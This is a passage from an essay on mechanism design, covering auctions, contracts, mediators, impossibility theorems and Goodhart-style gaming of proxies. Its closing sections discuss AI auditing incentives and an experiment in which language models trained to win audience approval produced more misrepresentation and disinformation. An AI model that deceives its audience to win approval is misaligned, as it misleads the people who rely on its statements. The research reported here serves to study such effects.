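A designer could ask for sealed bids, hold many rounds of bidding or invent a more complicated procedure, and nobody could check every possibility one at a time. The revelation principle makes this unnecessary, because an incentive-compatible mechanism that only asks people for their private information can produce any outcome that another mechanism produces in equilibrium.

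The two-bidder auction in which winners pay their own bids illustrates the proof. In equilibrium, both people bid half their value. Suppose the auctioneer instead asks for their values and promises to bid half the reported value for each of them. Someone who values the painting at $80 and says so gets a bid of $40. Reporting $60 would produce a bid of $30, but $40 was already their best bid in the original auction, so they gain nothing by lying. The same argument applies to any mechanism, with the designer promising to play each person's equilibrium strategy for them.

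A theorist can therefore test whether failure is inevitable under any rules in a given setting by looking only at mechanisms in which people report the truth. If one of them gives a good outcome, failure is not inevitable in that setting. If none does, no other mechanism will either, and theorists use this reasoning to prove some of the impossibility results that limit mechanism design.

A procedure with several rounds can still be useful in practice. Nisan points out that it may greatly reduce how much participants must communicate or calculate, for instance when they bid on combinations of many items.

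### Adding a contract

Cities and fishing fleets can seldom start from scratch. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules added to an existing game. It considers only rules that leave players free to act as they did before and that bring in no outside wealth.

One of their games is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard social dilemma for two players. A player who cooperates gives up 1 unit so that the other player gets 2. The table shows the row player's payoff first.

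| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the dominant strategy. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Now suppose they have a binding contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. The defector is left with 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is dominant. Any payment above 1 would also make cooperation dominant. When both cooperate, no money changes hands, just as nobody paid the toll on Braess's link.

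The players also need a reason to sign. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, a player gets 1 by refusing and 2 if both sign. The same condition could have made the pact among Alexander's fish farmers work. If an enforceable pact took effect only once all thousand had signed, a farmer who refused would block it and earn nothing instead of $700. The drawback is that a single farmer who refuses anyway leaves everyone with nothing.

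Joint acceptance also matters in the two-player game. Tewolde and colleagues cite Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed in 2005 that unilateral promises of payment do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Talk without commitment also fails in the prisoner's dilemma, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs and defecting is still dominant. Talk is enough when neither side gains by breaking the agreement, as when two drivers agree on which side to pull over to let an ambulance through. Tewolde and colleagues point out that the prisoner's dilemma also isn't solved by a third party who only recommends moves, or by letting one player commit to a move in advance.

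### Repetition and reputation

Players who will meet again may not need a contract. Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Under a strategy called the grim trigger, a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. If both players use it, each expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in each later one:

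3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it gives no advantage if the players expect at least one more round on average.

The threat is credible because once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect from then on, and the best reply to defection is to defect. Game theorists call such a combination of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means it is an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, even from points the players never reach if they follow these strategies.

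The players must not know which round will be the last. If they did, they would both defect in that round, since no later punishment could follow. That would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Under the grim trigger, a single mistake also ends cooperation for good. If each player defects by mistake once in 100 rounds, the chance of this happening is about 2% in every round. A milder strategy is to defect for two rounds after a breach and then cooperate again. A cheat still gains 1 but now loses only δ + δ², so cooperation requires δ to be at least about 0.62, which means a more durable relationship than the grim trigger needs.

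If partners change every round, the victim of a defection may not get a chance to punish the defector, but the defector's future partners can if they know about it. Tewolde and colleagues use a rule that labels everyone "good" at first. A player who defects against a good partner becomes "bad" permanently. Good players cooperate with each other and defect against bad players.

For this to work, people need to know how often somebody has defected, against whom, and whether that partner had a bad label. Without the partner's label, a player who punished a cheat would look like a cheat too. Designers therefore need a way to keep and share trustworthy records, which is harder when agents can act anonymously.

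### Public mediators

A mediator is a third party that can make moves for a player, but only if that player delegates to it. In the mediated game defined in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each player chooses a move, as in the original game, and also chooses whether to delegate.

In one of the paper's games, players book tables at restaurants with a fixed number of chairs. If too many people book the same restaurant, some are chosen at random to eat there and the rest go without dinner. A mediator that makes several bookings could send some diners to a restaurant with free chairs. Players who prefer to book for themselves still can.

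A public mediator announces in advance what it will do in every case. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. The table gives one player's payoffs.

| Player's choice | Other delegates | Other defects alone | Other cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect alone | 1 | 1 | 3 |
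| Cooperate alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than another choice, and it is better than defecting independently when the other player delegates. It is therefore a dominant strategy, even without payments or repeated play. Delegation is safe because the mediator will not cooperate with a player who does not delegate.

Traffic is a natural application, since many drivers already let a navigation service choose their route. On Pigou's roads, a service could send a random half of its users down the narrow road each day, which would make the average trip 45 minutes. A driver who ignored the service could take the narrow road every day and need only 30 minutes. To deter this, the service could announce that if anybody opts out, it will send all its users down the narrow road. Opting out would then mean a trip of an hour. But a single driver who opted out anyway would add 15 minutes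 to everyone else's average trip, so this design works much better for two players than for a city's drivers.

Better designs may exist. In *Routing Mediators* (2007), Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz identified a natural class of mediators that can produce fair and efficient traffic that remains stable even if groups of drivers plan a deviation together.

### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers contracts, mediators, repetition and reputation. It applies to any game with a finite number of players and moves in which some combination of moves would give every player more than an equilibrium does. A contract or a mediator can make the better payoffs possible in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition or reputation with full records can do the same if the chance of another round is high enough.

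The proofs all follow the pattern of the grim trigger. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome. If anyone deviates, or rejects the contract or mediator, they all go back to the old equilibrium. Since that was already an equilibrium, nobody gains by refusing to go back. Each ingredient was already known in some form. The theorem matters here because it covers any such game, not only the prisoner's dilemma.

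This argument has a serious limit because the good equilibrium need not be the only one. In the social dilemmas the paper studies, universal defection usually remains an equilibrium too. If one player will defect in every round, the other can do no better than defect. If one player will reject the contract, the other's signature makes no difference. In the mediated game, two players who both defect without delegating get 1 each, and neither gains by being the only one to delegate. Rules that make cooperation possible do not guarantee that players will choose it. When Tewolde and colleagues tried all four additions on language models, some worked far better than others.

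The same problem affects rules that designers write from scratch. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the buyer's is higher. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that this mechanism has infinitely many equilibria. In the best of them the traders do as well as their private information allows, and in the worst they gain nothing.

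Designers can sometimes get rid of bad equilibria. In 1977 Eric Maskin gave general conditions under which a mechanism can make every equilibrium a good one, and later work showed how to modify the double auction to achieve this. Some kinds of contract can also rule out equilibria with low total welfare, but Tewolde and colleagues note that these contracts may divide the gains very unequally.

### What the proofs refute

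These results disprove the claim that interacting optimizers must fail whatever the rules are. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract that costs nothing to operate removes the whole loss without making the players any less selfish. In a second-price auction, bidders do no worse for knowing nothing about each other. This answers part of Manheim's argument from incomplete models, because a bidder with a dominant strategy does not need a model of anyone else.

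Failure is still the default, because the two players defect unless somebody writes the contract and makes it binding. Repetition is a partial exception, since players who happen to keep meeting may start to cooperate without a designer. But they may also get stuck in mutual defection, which is an equilibrium of the repeated game too.

The proofs refute the strong reading only where their conditions hold. Its defenders can still argue that those conditions seldom hold in practice, or cite the impossibility theorems, which apply even when enforcement is perfect.

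### What the proofs take for granted

The designer has to know who is taking part and what they can do. VCG can choose the worse outcome if one participant poses as two. Suppose agent 1 still values A at 10 and its only rival values B at 5, so A should win. If the rival registers under two names and reports a value of 11 under each, B wins by 22 to 10. The rival pays nothing under either name, because B would still have won by 11 to 10 without that name's report. Total value falls from 10 to 5. Contracts have a similar weakness, since they cannot penalize a harmful action that nobody thought to define.

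Outcomes must also be measurable. A contract against defection works only if a court can tell who defected. If the court catches a lone defector half the time, a payment of 2 costs the defector only 1 on average, which equals the gain from defecting. A payment of 3 would restore the incentive to cooperate, provided the defector could afford it. Repetition and reputation depend on accurate records of past behaviour, and VCG requires people to know what each option is worth to them.

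Auctions and contracts need enforceable payments as well. The winner must pay the price, and the lone defector must hand over the 2. VCG also measures everyone's values in money, so a rich participant's willingness to pay $10 counts as much as a poor one's. Mediators don't need payments, but players must be able to trust them to carry out the announced plan. Repetition needs neither payments nor a trusted third party, but it requires that players can't escape punishment by leaving or changing their names.

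The proofs for auctions and VCG cover only one participant lying at a time, not side deals. Vickrey assumed that bidders did not collude, but worried about what would happen if they did. Suppose the three highest bids for a painting are $100, $90 and $40. If the top bidder and a corrupt agent of the seller pay the second bidder to drop out, the price falls from $90 to $40 and they have $50 to share. A dishonest seller could instead raise the price to $99 by slipping in a false bid. Vickrey proposed that a trustworthy person hold all the bids and that the winner be allowed to see the second-highest.

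Finally, the designer has to want the good outcome. A seller who only wants money can use the same mathematics. If bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from zero to $100, this seller earns the most by refusing any bid below $50. With two bidders, the painting then stays unsold a quarter of the time, even if it is worth nothing to the seller. Intermediaries may also have their own aims. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz) examines how much society loses when people can take part only through mediators, each of whom looks after its own clients and ignores everyone else.

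The theorem on contracts and mediators also covers only the players' payoffs. Two colluding petrol stations could use a grim trigger to protect their profits, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that research on cooperation could help agents collude.

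## What no set of rules can achieve, and how much is lost

Even a rule-maker who can enforce any rules and wants the best result for everyone may be unable to avoid some loss, because they cannot see what people want or how hard they work. Four theorems identify good properties that no set of rules can combine, and they settle whether some loss must occur. But people who call failure inevitable and those who call it a design choice also disagree about how large that loss has to be.

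### Voting without payments

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the voting theorem that Manheim cites as grounds for pessimism. Suppose five people each vote for one of three options, A, B or C, with ties broken alphabetically. Two people want A and two want B. The fifth likes C best, then B, then A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins. The fifth person can vote for B instead and get their second choice rather than their last.

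A different way of counting votes might remove one temptation to vote dishonestly, but it would create another. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings, some voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The theorem assumes that at least three options can win, voters may hold any ranking and no single voter always decides the winner.

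Each condition matters. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. Honesty can also be safe when preferences follow a pattern. Suppose five neighbours want speed limits of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 miles per hour, and each prefers a limit closer to their own favourite. They agree to adopt the middle proposal. The neighbour who wants 50 gets 30, and would still get 30 after asking for 90. Asking for less than 30 could only move the limit further from 50. Payments, as in VCG, can also make honesty safe.

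Lying does not always make the outcome worse. In the first example, the fifth voter's lie replaces A with B, which three of the five people prefer. The theorem also doesn't measure how much is lost, because rankings don't show how much better one option is than another.

### Balancing the budget

Payments make honesty possible, but they don't always balance the budget. VCG left three villages $30,000 short for their bridge, and in other cases it collects a surplus that the rule-maker has trouble returning.

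VCG belongs to a family of rules called Groves schemes, which pay each participant the total value that the others report for the chosen outcome, plus or minus an amount that the participant's own report cannot affect. As Holmstrom (1979) reports, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that when no preferences can be ruled out, only Groves schemes make honesty a dominant strategy and always choose the best outcome. So if no Groves scheme can always balance its budget, no rule with those two properties can.

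A small example shows why none can. Two neighbours are deciding whether to put up a free streetlight. Each would either gain $3 from it or lose $1, so the light should go up unless both would lose. A Groves scheme pays each neighbour what the other gains, or charges them what the other loses, and then adds or subtracts an amount that depends only on the other's report.

- If both like the light, the payments before adjustment come to 3 + 3 = $6.
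- If only one likes it, that neighbour pays $1 and the other receives $3, a total of $2.
- If neither likes it, the light stays down and the payments are zero.

The budget balances only if the adjustments add up to −6 in the first case, −2 in each case where the neighbours disagree, and 0 in the last case. Each neighbour's adjustment depends only on whether the other likes the light, so there are four adjustments in all. The first and last cases, where the neighbours agree, together use each of the four once, and so do the two cases where they disagree. The same four numbers would therefore have to add up to both −6 and −4, which is impossible.

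If these were the only possible values, the neighbours could put up the light whenever either of them wanted it, without any payments. That rule fails if somebody might lose $5, and Green and Laffont's theorem concerns schemes that work for any values.

The size of the loss depends on what happens to the payments. In the earlier choice between options A and B, VCG produced an outcome worth 13 and collected 7. If nobody may receive the 7, the three agents are left with 6, less than the 10 they would have had from option A without payments. If the money goes to an outsider whose welfare also counts, nothing is lost.

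A weaker standard of honesty also solves the problem. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet required only that honesty be best on average when everyone else is honest. In their scheme, each participant receives a payment equal to the average benefit that their report brings to the others. The others can fund this payment without changing their own incentives, because their reports don't affect its size. *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* (Laffont and Maskin, 1982) describes similar progress with rules that only have to work in equilibrium, including a 1977 scheme by Theodore Groves and John Ledyard for public goods. But under d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme, some people may expect to end up worse off than if they had stayed away.

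### Trade between two people

If people can refuse to take part, there may be no set of rules that guarantees an efficient outcome, even for a single sale. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, and any value within each range can occur. Nobody subsidizes the trade, and either person can refuse to take part if they expect to lose. Under these conditions, no rules can ensure that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The revelation principle extends this result to every form of haggling.

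Suppose the seller's cost of giving up the object, c, and the buyer's value, v, are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The value exceeds the cost half the time, by 1/3 on average, so ideal trade would produce an average gain of 1/6. VCG achieves this by charging the buyer c and paying the seller v. Somebody must supply the difference, which is the entire gain from the trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that any fully efficient voluntary mechanism needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6.

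Without a subsidy, the best mechanism in this case is a double auction with a price halfway between the two offers. In its best equilibrium, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v is at least 1/4 more than c. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade that could have benefited both.

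Let d stand for the difference v − c. Large differences are rarer than small ones, and a positive difference of d has probability density 1 − d. The average gain is therefore

∫ d(1 − d) dd, taken from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64,

or about 84% of the ideal 1/6. The auction misses 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the traders miss the deals that matter least. Two simpler rules do somewhat worse.

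| Rule | Chance of a trade | Share of ideal gains |
|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever v exceeds c, with a subsidy | 50% | 100% |
| Price halfway between the offers, in the best equilibrium | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2, which either person may refuse | 25% | 75% |
| Coin toss for who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 25% | 75% |

Other distributions of value and cost can be less favourable. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best voluntary, unsubsidized mechanism always keeps at least half of the ideal gains if value and cost are independent. No higher guarantee is possible. Earlier results had placed this guarantee between 32% and 74%.

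The best mechanism depends on the distributions, which a rule-maker may not know. With the coin toss, only the traders need to know them. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof by Ilya Segal that the coin toss achieves at least half as much as the best mechanism. This is because whoever makes the offer does at least as well as they would under any other voluntary rules, and each trader makes it half of the time.

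The loss also depends on who owns the object at the start. Suppose two people each own half of a boat, and each values the whole boat at anything from 0 to 1. They agree that whoever reports the higher value will buy the other's half for a third of that value. Someone who values the boat at v and reports r can expect an average result of

rv − r²/2 + 1/6,

which is highest when r = v. Honesty is therefore each person's best reply to honesty, and the boat goes to the person who values it more. Each also expects at least 1/24 more than the v/2 they would have from keeping their half. Nobody knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so exaggerating might mean overpaying and understating might mean giving up the boat too cheaply. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, examine when full efficiency is possible for two people and two assets.

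More traders also reduce the loss. Suppose three buyers value an item at $90, $80 and $60, and three sellers have costs of $20, $40 and $50. Three trades would gain $120 in total. A rule that Preston McAfee devised in 1992 cancels the least valuable trade and uses that buyer's value and that seller's cost as the prices for the others. The remaining buyers each pay $60 and the remaining sellers each receive $50. No trader can improve their own price by lying, there is no deficit, and the two trades gain $110. According to Hartline, when k trades are worthwhile, the rule achieves at least 1 − 1/k of the possible gain, which is 90% for ten trades and 99% for a hundred.

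### Sharing what a team produces

Rules for teams are hard to design because effort is hidden. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies groups in which everyone can see the total output but not who contributed what. Its opening theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) states it, is that no contract that divides all the output among the members can induce them to choose efficient levels of effort.

Suppose two people exert efforts e₁ and e₂, their output is e₁ + e₂, and an effort of e costs the person who makes it e²/2. At the margin, a unit of effort adds 1 to output and costs e, so the ideal effort is 1 each. Output is then 2, effort costs 1 in total, and the surplus is 1. If they share the output equally, each gets only half of what they add and stops at an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1, effort costs 1/4 in total, and the surplus is 3/4, or 75% of the ideal.

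Larger teams do much worse. With n people on equal shares, each exerts an effort of 1/n, and the team achieves (2n − 1)/n² of the ideal surplus. That is 19% for ten people and 2% for a hundred. These figures depend on equal shares and this cost of effort. The theorem implies only that some loss remains under every contract that pays out exactly what the team produces.

The usual explanation is that people work fully only if they keep everything they add, and two people can't both keep the same dollar. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls a version of this argument a "fake proof" because it ignores contracts with sudden jumps in pay, such as a bonus for reaching a target. But jumps don't help. Suppose both partners work at the ideal level and one cuts their effort from 1 to 0.9. This saves them 0.095 in effort, so deterring them requires cutting their pay by at least that much. Nobody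 can tell who slacked, so the other partner must lose at least as much. Total pay then falls by at least 0.19 while output falls by only 0.10, so the contract no longer pays out everything the team produces.

An outsider can solve the problem by taking the leftover money. If each partner receives the whole output minus 1, each keeps everything they add and so chooses an effort of 1. Output is then 2, each partner gets 1 and the outsider gets nothing. Holmstrom concludes that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships.

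But the outsider profits when somebody slacks. If one partner cuts their effort to 0.9, each partner gets 0.9 and the outsider keeps 0.1. The slacker is only 0.005 worse off after the saving in effort, so a secret payment of 0.01 from the outsider would leave both better off.

According to *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017), repeated play is another remedy because team members can reward one another for continued effort. Better information can also help. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that pays out the whole output and still gives efficient effort, as long as pay can depend on even an imprecise ranking of the members' efforts.

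### Why a first-price auction keeps at least half

Where no rules can remove all loss, theorists can still prove a limit on how bad the result can be. They use the price of anarchy, which here means the welfare of the worst equilibrium as a percentage of the best attainable welfare, so 100% means no loss. The extra third of travel time on Pigou's roads comes from this kind of comparison.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. When the bidders differ, the equilibrium may be too complicated to write down. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) shows that a guarantee is possible without finding that equilibrium.

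Take a bidder who values a painting at v, and let p be the winning bid in equilibrium. The bidder could bid v/2 instead. This either wins, for a gain of v/2, or loses because somebody else has bid at least v/2. In both cases,

gain from bidding v/2 ≥ v/2 − p.

In equilibrium, no bidder can do better on average by switching to this bid, so each must already be doing at least as well. Now apply the inequality to whoever has the highest value, V. Everyone else could also bid half their value without risking a loss. All the bidders together therefore gain at least V/2 − p on average. The seller receives p. Adding this to the bidders' gains gives

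welfare ≥ V/2 on average,

which is half of the best possible. The bidders need not know who has the highest value, since half of one's own value is a bid that anyone can work out.

If bidders consider a carefully chosen random bid instead of v/2, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or 63%. No higher guarantee holds in general when the bidders' values can be related. For independent values, Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, found that the exact guarantee is about 86%. In their worst case, one bidder always has the highest value and faces many weaker bidders, each with almost no chance of winning. Most auctions lose less, and those where everyone's value comes from the same distribution lose nothing. When Ann values a painting at $80 and Ben's value is anything from zero to $100, the auction loses an average of about $2 out of an average highest value of $82.

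The proof also covers bidders who never settle into an equilibrium, as long as each does at least as well over time as they would have by always bidding half their value. But it assumes that bidders want to maximize the difference between their value and the price they pay. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) studies bidding software with other aims.

Other auctions have weaker guarantees. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2012) studies a format that search engines have used to sell advertising slots. Each advertiser pays just enough to keep its slot. If advertisers know one another's values and settle on fixed bids, the auction achieves at least 78% of the best possible welfare. If they are uncertain about their rivals and about how many people will click, the proved guarantee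 drops to 34%.

### Collusion, false names and overbidding

VCG is especially vulnerable to collusion, because two real participants can use the same trick as one participant posing as two. Suppose one agent values option A at 10, while two others value option B at 4 and 3. If those two agree to report 11 each, they get B and pay nothing, and total value falls from 10 to 7.

The rule doesn't limit this loss. The two agents would have won with the same reports even if B had been worth only a penny to each of them. Their pact doesn't need enforcement either, since neither agent gains by reporting truthfully while the other reports 11. Every Groves scheme is vulnerable to collusion, even if only one group can form.

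Reliable identity checks would stop false names but not a pact of this kind. A second-price auction of one item is safe from false names, because an extra bid from the winner can only raise the price. The danger arises when separate bids can add up to beat a rival, as in a group decision or a sale of several items.

The second-price auction also has bad equilibria without any collusion. Suppose a bidder who values a painting at $1 bids $100, and a bidder who values it at $100 bids nothing. The first gets the painting for free, and the second would have to pay $100 to win it, so neither gains by changing their bid. Roughgarden and colleagues therefore need to assume that people don't bid above their values. This is reasonable for a single item, where bidding your true value is a dominant strategy.

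### Items that are worth more together

The 63% guarantee also holds when a seller auctions many items separately, provided that owning one item never makes another more valuable. It fails for items that are worth more together, such as a left and a right shoe. A bidder who wants only the pair may pay for one shoe and lose the other. Roughgarden and colleagues report that when many items depend on one another in this way, separate first-price auctions may achieve less than 1% of the best possible welfare.

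Allowing bids for whole bundles does not necessarily help. In an example adapted from Hartline, a seller has 100 items. A hundred bidders each want a different item and value it at $1. Two others want the full set but value it at only $1 each. The seller accepts the combination of bids with the highest total, and the winners pay what they bid. If the two large bidders offer $1 each and everyone else offers nothing, one of the large bidders wins. Nobody can gain by changing only their own bid, since a single-item bidder would have to offer more than $1 to win. Welfare is $1, but it would be $100 if each single-item bidder got the item they wanted.

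The seller could instead rank each bid by its amount divided by the square root of the number of items it covers. With 100 items, the $1 bid for the full set would count as 10 cents, so a single-item bidder could beat it with 11 cents. This rule guarantees only about 6% of the best possible welfare for 100 items, but as the number of items grows, no rule under which winners pay their bids can improve on its guarantee by more than a constant factor.

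VCG would choose the best allocation if bidders could describe their values in full, but with 50 items, each bidder might have to price more than a quadrillion bundles. Roughgarden and colleagues describe a theorem showing that if bidders may value combinations in any way, no auction with a manageable number of bids can guarantee a fixed share of the maximum welfare. Such an auction would provide a quick way to find a good allocation, but earlier work had proved that finding one requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

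The weak reading of "inevitable" is therefore a theorem for Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders and for teams that must share out everything they produce. Where the loss is provably small, as in an auction of one item or a market with many traders, these results don't support the strong reading. The strong reading has better mathematical support for large bundles, where no simple auction has a useful guarantee. But that theorem concerns the worst possible preferences, so anyone defending the strong reading would have to show that real bidders' preferences are nearly as difficult.

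## What happens when the metric itself can be gamed

In Holmstrom's teams, everyone can see how much the team produces, but often nobody can measure the result that matters. A school can count correct answers on a test but can't directly measure how much its pupils understand, and a shopping site can track its sales but not whether its advertisements misled anyone. The rules then have to reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. People who think failure is inevitable expect participants to raise the proxy in whatever way is easiest, as Goodhart's law suggests, while mechanism designers try to write rules that make honest work the easiest way to raise it.

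### Paying for quality and getting show

Suppose a school pays a teacher a reward of b for each point on a test. The teacher can add q points through real teaching and s points by coaching pupils in test tricks, which is only show. The school sees the total, q + s. Each kind of effort costs the teacher half its square, so the teacher's gain is

b(q + s) − q²/2 − s²/2,

which is highest when q = b and s = b. Doubling the reward doubles the learning and the show together, and half of the score is show whatever the reward.

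Suppose a point of learning is worth 1 to the pupils and a point of show is worth nothing. Welfare is the value of the learning minus the cost of the teacher's effort. Rewards and penalties only move money between the school and the teacher, so they cancel out.

| Rule | Learning | Show | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| Reward of 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
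| Reward of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward of 1, penalty of 1 per point of show | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Without a penalty, the best reward is 1/2, which achieves only half of the ideal welfare. A reward of 1 doubles the score, but the burden of the effort then equals the value of the learning. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of conflict in 1991 as the multitask problem. They used it to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work, since a large bonus for that part draws effort away from the rest.

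If an inspector can recognize coaching, it can be penalized. A penalty of b for each point of show cancels what the point earns, so the teacher stops coaching and the school can safely raise the reward to 1. The score falls from 2 to 1, but welfare rises from zero to the ideal. With a weaker penalty of 1/2 and a reward of 3/4, the teacher still coaches a little, but welfare reaches 7/16, or 88% of the ideal.

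The penalty has to be larger when checks are rare, as with the court that catches only some defectors. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies a similar condition to an AI system and its auditor, who also has incentives. An auditor who earns a bonus for each violation and bears a cost for each audit has no reason to check a system that always behaves. If audits deterred all misbehaviour, the auditor would therefore stop checking, and the system would again gain from misbehaving. Paying the auditor for audits instead of violations could prevent this.

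### When a scoring rule can reward honest effort

Inspection isn't always possible. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out what an evaluator can achieve with a scoring rule alone in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only certain features, such as test and homework scores, and combines them into a grade that never falls when a feature improves.

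In their main example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both the test and homework scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. Studying is slower than the dishonest way to raise either score. But if the two scores count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds. If only the test counts, cheating is best because it adds 3 points an hour to the grade instead of 2.

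The outcome depends on how much dishonest effort it takes to replace an hour of study. Here the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which together take more than an hour. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each. The student could then replace every hour of study and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise the scores further. No grading scheme can prevent that, because any scheme that rewards higher scores also rewards the switch.

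Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no scoring rule can induce the action the evaluator wants if some mix of other actions produces features at least as good for less total effort. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the features can induce it, and they give an efficient way to find the weights. The evaluator has to know how effort turns into features, which may be difficult in practice. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who don't fully understand how the evaluator will judge them. Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping the rule secret is not a good defence against gaming, because information leaks out through the decisions and gives insiders an advantage.

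This impossibility result holds only for a fixed list of features. If changing the grading weights can't stop students from cheating, a teacher could add an oral exam that only studying helps with. To show that gaming is inevitable, one would have to argue that no practical measurement can distinguish honest work from the appearance of it.

### Language models that compete for approval

Competition can raise the reward for each point of a proxy. When customers choose between two nearly identical products, a slightly more appealing advertisement may win the whole sale. In the teacher model, this is like raising b, which improves welfare while b is below 1/2 and reduces it above that, unless somebody penalizes the show.

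In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less truthful. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two texts about the same product, candidate or article, commented on them and chose one.

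El and Zou compared rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the texts that most of the characters preferred, with text feedback, which also trains it to predict the characters' comments. They trained on 1,024 items in each market and tested on 1,024 others. The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. They then used GPT-4o to check the texts for five kinds of bad behaviour.

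| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
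| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most of the changes were small in absolute terms. Qwen's sales misrepresentation rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 to about 15 pitches in 1,024. Its social media disinformation nearly tripled after text feedback, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different runs. The sales increase was Llama's after rejection fine-tuning, when its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the 14% rise followed text feedback.

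The measure of disinformation is also crude. It flags any number that does not appear in the source, so it counts a correct figure from the model's training data as disinformation and misses a lie that contains no numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language still rose by an average of 19%, and sales misrepresentation by 18%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

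El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches written by Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, so the gain in appeal carried over to real people. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs. The experiment also doesn't show whether the more appealing pitches misled anyone.

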